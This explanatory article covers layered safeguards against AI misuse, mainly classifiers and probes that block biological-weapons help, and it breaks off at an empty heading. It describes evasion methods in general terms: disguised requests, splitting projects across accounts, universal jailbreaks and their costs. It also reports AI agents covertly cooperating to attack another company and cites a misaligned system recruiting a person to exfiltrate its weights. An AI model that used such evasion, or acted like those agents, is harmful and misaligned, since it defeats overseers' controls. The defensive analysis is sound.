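# Layered guardrails and human-machine teams as safeguards against AI misuse

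## How layers and human reviewers are meant to stop misuse

Companies that offer powerful AI models to the public use several safeguards because no single one works every time. Some act on the model during training. Others check who the users are, scan requests and replies, track accounts over time or pass doubtful cases to a person. A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse. A layer is one guardrail in a set that protects against the same harm. Engineers call the use of several layers defence in depth, since harm should then occur only if every layer fails. Both the idea and the doubts about when it works long predate AI.

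### Misuse, mistakes and models that act on their own

Misuse occurs when a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm, or in ways that its provider or the law does not allow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse somewhat more narrowly, as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker might get a system's help with an attack on critical infrastructure. The paper separates misuse from misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and from mistakes, in which it does so unknowingly. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harms that arise among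 many people, organisations and systems with no single one at fault.

In practice, these cases differ in their adversary. Accidents have none, and ordinary testing does much to prevent them. Misuse has a human adversary, who can lie about their purpose, rephrase a refused request and return the next day under another name. When a model acts on its own, the model is the adversary. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a case of this last kind, in which, in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure.

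Misuse and misalignment overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights out of the company. Some safeguards, especially monitoring, also help protect against both.

### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a person with little training in biology wants to produce a dangerous pathogen and opens an account with a chatbot provider to ask for help.

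Months before, the developer may have applied the earliest layer, filtering the training data to remove documents on weapons and similar subjects so that the model never learned from them. Clever phrasing alone does not defeat filtering, because it acts on documents rather than on users' requests. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a model cannot produce information that was absent from its initial training unless someone supplies it later, through further training or in the conversation itself. Filtering has other limits. Much of biology is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, and a model without it would be a poor assistant to vaccine researchers. A model may also piece a dangerous capability together from harmless material, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.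 *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) finds that filtering may work better against complex harms such as weapon development than against simple ones such as offensive text. Filtering is also slow to improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with training data as expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback.

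The next layer is safety training. After the model has learned from its data, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, partly by showing it examples of good refusals and partly by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. The model processes the whole conversation, so it can respond to context that a simple word filter would miss. But the Frontier Model Forum describes current safety training as a change in surface behaviour that leaves the underlying capability in place. A jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, exploits that remaining capability. Developers can train against known jailbreaks, but if they overdo this, the model starts to refuse ordinary medical questions.

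Access checks screen users, because a microbiologist at a vaccine laboratory and our would-be attacker can type the same sentence. A provider that has verified a user's identity, employer and purpose has some basis for deciding who gets access to what. It can then give vetted researchers a more permissive version of the model and everyone else a restricted one. These checks don't reveal what users do after they gain access, and they don't stop someone with a stolen login or a vetted scientist with bad intentions.

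A classifier is a smaller automated model that labels a request, a reply or an action as allowed or not. An input classifier scans the request before the model answers it. An output classifier scans the reply, which can be plainly dangerous even when the request was heavily disguised. Some output classifiers can stop a reply while the model is still producing it. Developers can also use a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of the text. Probes need little compute and can detect a problem even when the request and reply both look innocent, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can evade classifiers built from prompted language models by splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. The same weakness probably affects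 any safeguard that judges one exchange at a time.

Account monitoring addresses that weakness by using an account's history, where ten questions that each look like homework can turn out to be parts of one project. Stored logs also let staff return to old conversations when they learn of a new kind of misuse and find what their classifiers missed. However, monitoring is slower, so the dangerous answer may already have gone out, and it reduces privacy for everyone whose conversations the provider keeps.

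When an automated layer flags a case, a person may review it. In Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees assess flagged content when the automated classification is too uncertain or the context is complex. A reviewer can weigh ambiguous evidence and check facts outside the transcript, such as whether the laboratory a user names exists. Depending on what the reviewer finds, the provider may block a reply, close the session or, in severe cases, go to the police. But human review is slow, and no company could apply it to every conversation.

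The last barriers are outside the AI company. Even with good instructions, our attacker needs materials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore includes controls on reagents in its account of defence in depth, and the Frontier Model Forum adds the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A firm can screen an order without seeing the chat, so its check works just as well if the customer got the instructions from a rival's model, a model that anyone can download, or a textbook. Other outside measures, such as disease surveillance or, against hacking, rapid repair of software flaws, limit the damage instead of preventing the attempt.

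### How two reports sort the layers

There is no agreed list of safeguards. Bengio and colleagues group them by when they act: during training, when a model goes into a product, after deployment, and finally in society at large, to help it resist or recover from harm. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, groups five practices by where they act: the model, the deployment or governance. It has a narrower scope, covering only extreme misuse by non-state actors, particularly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

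| Safeguard | Place in the scheme of Bengio and colleagues | Place in the scheme of GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Training | Model |
| Safety training | Training | Model |
| Classifiers and other monitors | Deployment | Deployment |
| Access control | No separate place among the technical stages | Deployment |
| Watermarks and tracing of AI content | After deployment | Not among the five practices |
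| Tests before release | Institutional risk management | Governance |
| Resilience of society | Final layer | Not among the five practices |

The schemes also differ in how they treat tests. A test before release doesn't block any requests, but GovAI includes it because the results inform whether and on what conditions a company releases a model, and how it designs the other safeguards. A bad test can therefore weaken several layers at once. Sorting safeguards by stage can also hide shared weaknesses, because two safeguards in different rows of a diagram may still depend on the same training examples or the same written policy.

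### From trenches to Swiss cheese

Wellock (2016), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase "defence in depth" to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches to prevent a breakthrough of the front line. During the Second World War, the people responsible for safety at the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling, and ended with a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. According to a 1957 government study quoted in NRC (2016), the loss of a reactor core would endanger the public only if two further lines of defence also failed. The phrase "defence in depth" itself seems to have entered nuclear work at Hanford in 1958.

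By the 1990s the concept had a formal structure. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels:

1. Careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control and surveillance systems detect abnormal operation and correct it.
3. Built-in safety systems handle the accidents that the designers planned for.
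4. Staff manage severe accidents that go beyond those plans.
5. Emergency services protect the public from radiation already released.

The advisers call the independence of the levels "a key element". A fire, a flood or a design error repeated in every copy of a component can damage several levels at once. Engineers physically separate equipment to protect against fires and floods, and they use different kinds of equipment for the same job, called diversity, to protect against repeated design errors. The IAEA document also states that having several defences does not justify running a plant while one of them is missing.

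The image most people now associate with layered defenses comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (2000). Some layers are engineered, some are people, and some are procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through.

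Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures built in earlier, sometimes years earlier. In an AI company, a tired reviewer who clears a dangerous conversation would be an active failure. A usage policy that overlooks some type of harm would be a latent condition, and a serious one, because the company may train its model, build its classifiers and instruct its reviewers from that policy, which would put the same hole in every layer.

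Separate safeguards in a hospital can fail together for the same reason. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes three checks that a surgeon is about to operate on the correct side of the body. In an emergency, haste can cause all three to fail: a hurried technologist mislabels the X-ray, nobody marks the unconscious patient, and the surgeon meets the patient for the first time in the operating room.

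The Swiss cheese metaphor also has a defect specific to misuse. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes Reason's model as one that draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action", but someone who wants to misuse an AI system looks for the holes. Specialists who protect nuclear sites against intruders face the same difficulty. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that the barriers around such a site are not independent layers, since each one only detects or delays an intruder and they all need a response to follow. The safeguards at an AI company could be similarly dependent if every classifier and account alarm sends its flags to one small team.

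### What several layers are worth

The numerical case for layers is a multiplication, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states as a formula. Call the share of harmful cases that a layer lets through its miss rate, *m*. If the layers fail independently, a harmful request gets past all of them with probability

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ.

If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, independently of one another, about 1 in 1,000 gets through all three. Of 1,000 requests, the first layer stops 900, the second stops 90 of the remaining 100, and the third stops 9 of the remaining 10. But if all three layers miss the same requests, the second and third stop none of the 100 that pass the first, so 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

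Reality should lie somewhere between, and even a little overlap can let many more harmful requests through. Suppose that all three layers always miss 1% of harmful requests and fail independently on the other 99%, with each layer still missing 10% overall. Each layer then misses about 9.1% of that other group, and about 1.1% of all harmful requests get past all three. That is roughly eleven times the share that would get through if the layers failed independently on every request, yet tests of each layer on its own would show no change. This tendency of two layers to miss the same cases more often than chance would predict is called correlated failure. Experiments on AI safeguards have found it, including one cited in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026). Developers therefore need to test safeguards together as well as separately. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) stresses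 using the same prompts for every layer, because that is how the layers operate in a working product.

An attacker can also overcome a 0.1% success rate by trying repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is 63%. That chance reaches 50% after 693 attempts. For comparison, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025, using inputs designed to get round the safeguards. If those tries had been independent, the success rate would have been nearly 7% per try.

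Real attempts are not independent. Sending identical text again may bring the same refusal. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who finds a jailbreak that works can reuse it until somebody notices.

Account monitoring can also limit the number of tries, a benefit that the multiplication leaves out. If a provider closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance of success on that account is about 2%, without any improvement in the classifiers. The attacker then needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 tries, and how hard those are to open depends on the access checks. Layers that act on different things can therefore strengthen each other, unlike the filters in a simple stack.

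### What the people in the system do

In a human-machine team, people and automated systems divide the work of deciding, checking or investigating. "Human oversight" can mean at least four different jobs in such a team.

An approver, who must agree before an action takes place, is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. Some developers have users confirm an AI agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The approver needs enough time to think about each case and enough information to tell what the action would do. An approver whose employer expects every request to go through in seconds can't review them properly.

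A supervisor, or person on the loop, watches a system that acts without waiting for approval and steps in when something looks wrong. The supervisor needs reliable alarms, a control that stops the system, and enough time to act before harm is done. According to the IAEA document, most severe nuclear accidents develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the plant's condition and restore what has failed. An AI agent, however, may finish its task before the supervisor has opened the alert.

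An investigator takes up a case after something has raised suspicion, and connects logs, accounts and outside information. This work depends less on speed and more on access to records and the authority to suspend users or alert other companies and the police. An auditor examines the safeguards themselves rather than individual cases, and needs technical skill, access to the system and enough independence to report bad news. Closely related is red teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards in order to find their weaknesses. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the protections, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. They also recommend giving the team advantages such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort.

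Reviewers thus all need time, information, authority and skill, in different proportions. The IAEA document similarly states that plant staff can respond constructively to situations that no automatic system could have covered, provided they have time, information and thorough training. On authority, Reason observes that the organisations with the best safety records shift control to the experts on the spot in an emergency.

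Reviewers' time is often scarce because harmful requests are rare, so a classifier can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer would need around 336 hours to check them all, and fewer than one in a hundred would be harmful. This review would correct the false alarms but would not catch the ten harmful requests the classifier missed, because the reviewer sees only flagged requests. To find those, someone has to check a sample of the requests the classifier let through.

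Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make even a well-equipped reviewer ineffective. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concludes that people often anchor on an AI system's recommendation and then gather information for or against it, so their judgment is not the independent check that the multiplication requires.

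## Blocking help with biological weapons

Human review is too slow for every conversation, so providers rely on the model's training and on classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Before and after conversations, people write the rules, test the safeguards by attacking them, vet users who ask for exemptions and investigate suspicious accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both work this way but use different methods to keep their layers from failing at the same time.

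### An attacker with dozens of questions

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a person with a basic scientific education who wanted a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would probably need weeks or months of guidance and have dozens of questions. A jailbreak that worked only once would give them little help. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain and which an attacker could use at every step of the project.

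Anthropic concedes that the assumption could be wrong. A novice might get a complete plan in one short session and carry it out without further help, and the company claims less protection against that case.

If the assumption holds, an imperfect safeguard can still be useful. Besides refusal training and real-time classifiers, Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations, pays contractors to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and offers up to $26,000 to anyone who reports a universal one. These extra measures don't block replies, but they help the company find and close a working jailbreak before an attacker has asked all those questions. Anthropic forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than 10–20% of days. The forecast depends on how quickly somebody reports each one.

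### Classifiers that learn from written rules

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution", a written list of rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. A language model uses the rules to write many invented conversations, and the developers train the classifiers on those.

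The first version, from early 2025, had one classifier for requests and another for replies. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, or about one in 260. A popular chatbot handles so many requests that many people would notice even this small increase.

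Anthropic tested early versions of the classifiers with people as well as with stored prompts. In a first round, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total, and none found a universal jailbreak. The company then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of them needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three more hours for the last one.

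The answers were also worse than those of an unguarded model. Graders checked them against lists of the details that such a model usually gives, and over the eight questions the jailbroken answers contained about 70% as many of these details as its answers did. Part of the gap arose because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

These results don't apply directly to the product. The challenge was about chemistry, and the classifiers that Anthropic deployed were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, which could make them weaker. On a set of attacks that had worked against an unguarded model, the version that Anthropic was preparing for release blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the system that had survived the first round of testing. The 1.7% miss rate is low, but it doesn't measure how well the classifiers would block attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

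### Reading the request and the reply together

New attacks soon exploited the gap between the two classifiers. Suppose a reply is "Heat it gently for two hours." A classifier that checks only replies cannot determine whether "it" is a soup or a nerve agent. The request would normally show which, but if the attacker has disguised it, a classifier that checks only requests may find nothing wrong. The harm becomes clear only when the request and reply are read together. In terms of the Swiss cheese model, the two slices had holes in the same place because neither classifier had access to the whole conversation.

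Such disguises make the model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two of them on a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A weapons recipe from a model impaired this much would contain many wrong steps. But the gap between the two disguises worried the researchers, because it suggests that an attacker could look for one that reduces accuracy less.

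Their remedy was an exchange classifier. It first reads the request alone. Then, as the model writes, it checks each new stretch of the reply together with everything that came before, and it can stop the reply partway through. The researchers' existing request classifier did this job well when given the replies too, so they did not need to train a new kind of classifier. But it was larger than the old reply classifier, and running it over every reply raised the cost of the safeguards by half.

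### A cheap first check

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues used a two-stage cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Screening 100 exchanges therefore took about as much compute as 43 runs of the large classifier, 33 for the first stage and 10 for the second. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

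Unlike defence in depth, where any layer can stop an attack, a cascade acts only when both stages flag a request. The second stage checks only what the first has flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but cannot catch attacks that the first stage missed. The researchers therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections, and accepted that it would also flag many harmless exchanges.

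The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe multiplies every activation by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*)

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t* from every layer of the neural network, *W* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%. This takes so little arithmetic that, in the paper's example, a probe on a mid-sized model needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate small classifier.

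Training the probe was less simple than its formula, because each training example has one label for the whole conversation but the probe has to give a score after every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one then turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared opening. The researchers dealt with this by giving nearly all the weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. The probe can then score the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless without penalty. A single confident flag in a harmless conversation is still penalised heavily, which is appropriate because one flag would cut off the reply to the user. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger a block.

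### Why two imperfect detectors beat one

When the probe's score is high enough, an external classifier reads the text of the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are the raw totals, before σ turns them into probabilities. Suppose the system blocks anything above zero. A cleverly worded attack might get −1 from the external classifier and +3 from the probe. Its final score is 1.2, so the system blocks it, although the classifier alone would have let it through. A legitimate virology question might get −3 from the classifier and +1 from the probe. Its final score is −0.8, so the system allows it, although the probe alone would have blocked it.

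Combining a probe with an external classifier helps only if the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compared how different detectors ranked a collection of jailbreak attempts. The probe and the external classifier agreed less with each other than two external classifiers did. Averaging the probe's scores with those of a small classifier also let fewer attacks through than averaging the scores of two classifiers, even though the second pair needed more compute. The researchers chose the weights for averaging on the same data they used to report the result, which slightly exaggerates the benefit, but equal weights did almost as well.

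The probe and the classifiers were trained on much the same examples, so the difference probably arises because the probe takes activations as input and the classifiers take text. Nuclear engineers build similar diversity into their equipment. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

The cascade also limits the benefit. In real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the external classifier. If the probe rates a harmful exchange as clearly harmless, that exchange never reaches the classifier.

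### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

For each version, Anthropic recruited outside testers through a bounty programme and gave them eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as many of the expected details as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk weakness. These are the results that Cunningham and colleagues report, along with each system's cost and the share of real requests it refused:

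| System | High-risk weaknesses | Queries by testers | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Cost (first row = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

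The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final system had the same rate of weaknesses as the first row, testers would find between three and four in 198,000 queries on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is also rough, because the systems protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty over time.

The systems can also be compared by how long testers took to break them. Four attacks on the separate classifiers worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found only one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the cascade or for the final system, on which testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours.

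However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The cascade had looked unbroken in the bounty because the people most able to break it were not taking part. A clean result for the final system could be misleading for the same reason.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in a "shadow deployment", which records what the classifier would have blocked without blocking it. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the separate classifiers in the table, a later build of the same design, already refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new architecture. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. Its clearest improvement is that it adds only about 1%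 extra computation, compared with almost 24% for the first version. A company under commercial pressure is much more likely to keep a safeguard running on all its traffic when it adds so little computation.

### Fallback and the safety margin

A safeguard can have a low rate of false alarms across all traffic but a very high rate among biologists. Anthropic openly accepted a high rate among biologists when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains. The company's tests had shown that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant help.

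Help with biological weapons is difficult to block because good and bad research can look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic parts of a snake venom. An attacker can therefore present a weapons project as an ordinary study.

Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmless, very likely harmless, dual-use and clearly harmful. Its classifier blocks the last two, along with some of the very likely harmless requests as a safety margin. At launch, this margin was wide enough to include questions about symptoms and lab results.

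Blocking so much was tolerable because of fallback. When the classifier fires, the system sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 5, which knows less about dangerous biology. A student who asks how viruses copy themselves still gets a decent answer, so a false alarm does less harm than a refusal would. But the defence then also depends on the older model, because rerouting a request would achieve little if Opus 5 could give an attacker useful help.

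In the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, so Fable 5 is unsuitable for professional drug development except through the separate access Anthropic plans to offer vetted researchers.

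The 85% drop in fallbacks concerns false alarms and gives almost no information about misses. Suppose that 10,000 requests a day fell back before the update, 20 of them from people with harmful aims, and that 1,500 fall back afterwards. The drop would be 85% whether those 1,500 included all 20 harmful requests or none of them. Anthropic's only statement about misses is that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

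A developer can cut false alarms by making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which need not increase misses. It can also demand more evidence before blocking, which lets more of both kinds through. Anthropic's description suggests it did the first, and its new rules and training data make that plausible. Even so, the update probably made harmful requests somewhat easier to disguise. At launch an attacker had to make a request look unrelated to biology, but now making it look like harmless biology may be enough.

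An earlier experiment shows this trade-off. When Anthropic retrained a classifier in 2025 on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. To judge the August update in the same way, one would need the fall in fallbacks and the results of the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, including disguised ones.

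### OpenAI's monitors and account reviews

OpenAI sorts biological risk into levels. "High" means that a model could help a novice with a known pathogen, and "Critical" means that it could help an expert create a new one. According to its *ChatGPT agent* system card (2025), OpenAI treated that product, which could browse the web and run code for users, as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. OpenAI's newest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), keeps both levels.

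OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the layers at length. As at Anthropic, a fast first stage checks every conversation and a slower second stage decides. Anthropic's first stage uses a probe to estimate whether an exchange is harmful, while OpenAI's uses fast classifiers to detect whether it touches on a dangerous subject at all. If any classifier flags the conversation, a second model reasons about where the reply falls in a detailed list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A subject filter is simpler to build and check, but it fails if an attacker can hide what the conversation is about.

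For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations. When they detect signs that the model is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen, runs a separate check, then blocks the reply or lets it continue.

OpenAI also tries to prevent correlated failure, or "decorrelate our safeguards", by teaching the model to refuse in a process separate from the training of the classifiers and account checks. Anthropic's probe and classifier share training data but take different inputs. The two approaches could be combined, but neither fixes a gap that comes from a shared written policy.

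The usual measure of a monitor is its recall, the share of harmful cases that it flags. For the reasoning stage, OpenAI reports performance comparable to that of its earlier GPT-5.5 safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a safeguarded version of GPT-6 Astra and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests that it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

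In OpenAI's own biology tests, the model without classifiers responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97% of dual-use ones. SecureBio's figure is lower even though it tested the safeguarded system, most likely because it chose different requests and drew the line between harmless and harmful differently. Recall depends on the test questions as well as the system, so it would be a mistake to compare one company's percentage with another's.

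SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a later test in which a good overall result hid a weak layer. SecureBio examined versions of OpenAI's next flagship model with and without classifiers. Versions with the full safeguards always refused a set of requests about evading the screening of DNA orders, while an early version without the classifiers rarely did. The model's own refusals had largely failed on this subject and the classifiers compensated, as defence in depth intends. But anyone who tested only the complete product would have missed the weakness, and a single jailbreak of the classifiers would have been enough to exploit it. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

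OpenAI acts on accounts as well as single conversations. Like Anthropic, it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about one answer slipping through than about a pattern of them. An account that crosses a risk threshold gets deeper automated review and, in some cases, review by a human investigator, who depends on automated flags to find it. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, make the model refuse a wider range of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or close the account. Enforcement is harder when another company builds a product on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI can tell that company's users apart only if the company chooses to send an identifier for each of them.

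### Government testers and the price of a jailbreak

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test these safeguards by agreement with the companies. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found that false statements planted in a prompt could mislead early classifiers and that requests disguised in various ways got past them. One universal jailbreak exposed a flaw so basic that Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards instead of patching the vulnerability.

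Anthropic gave the testers help that an ordinary attacker lacks: unprotected versions of its models, documents about the safeguards and earlier weaknesses, and the classifiers' live scores. The scores let them see whether each change to an attack brought them closer to success. Their successes therefore show which weaknesses exist, but not that an ordinary attacker could exploit them as quickly. The bounty programme, which draws many people with many styles of attack, finds other weaknesses.

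AISI also records how long its experts take to jailbreak a model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between two of the best-defended models, released six months apart. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the increase as 40-fold and limits it to certain kinds of malicious request. On one model, Davies reports, jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours and those for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes, which suggests that the extra protection covers little beyond the subjects a company has chosen to defend. His team still broke every system it tested. More capable models were hardly any harder to break than less capable ones, and Davies attributes the gains to the companies' effort and investment.

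More recent reports can't simply be used to extend that trend. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the same team had broken OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, but the testers wanted hacking tips, not biology help. In February, UK AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program searches for the jailbreaks, hours of expert work become a poor measure of how hard a system is to break.

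Seven hours of work is, on its own, a very small obstacle to somebody prepared to spend months on a weapon. It matters more if the attacker has to repeat that work because the provider keeps closing accounts and fixing weaknesses. Anthropic found that it could train a classifier against a newly reported jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and check it in another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret avoids this cycle until monitoring or another tester finds the same weakness. Anthropic considers that scenario unlikely, given how many people are looking for weaknesses.

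The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by how much money an attacker would have to spend. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it built a toolkit that automatically recombines known techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. The estimate assumes an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI did not use every attack it knew, so an expert might spend less.

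Breaking the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, including biology, cost $58. FAR.AI adds that all the weaknesses it found are of known types that other companies already defend against. At these prices, an attacker would have reason to target the best-defended model only if it offered help that the cheaper targets could not, and Anthropic believes that Fable 5 offers such help.

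## Two experiments on whether safeguards fail together

Anthropic pairs a probe with a text classifier because the two tend to miss different attacks. People who advise adding more layers usually assume that any two safeguards that work differently will also tend to miss different attacks. Two studies from 2026 tested this assumption. One attacked a set of safeguards around small chatbots, and the other compared how fixed rules and AI judges handled dangerous actions by AI agents.

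### From correlation to a joint miss rate

Suppose two layers check the same harmful requests. Their miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same requests. The share of requests that gets past both is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the product for independent layers. The second is the penalty for failing together.

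If two layers each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.43, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The square root is 0.09, and 0.43 × 0.09 is about 0.039. The joint miss rate is therefore 4.9%, compared with 1% from multiplying the miss rates alone. The second layer is still worth having because it stops about half of what the first one misses, although multiplication alone would imply that it stops nine tenths.

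The correlation can also be negative. If these two layers never missed the same request, ρ would be −0.11.

A low correlation isn't always good news, however, because it may just mean that one layer is far better than the other. The correlation can reach 1 only when both layers have the same miss rate. If one layer misses 3% of requests and the other misses 74%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.10, even if the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses.

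### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

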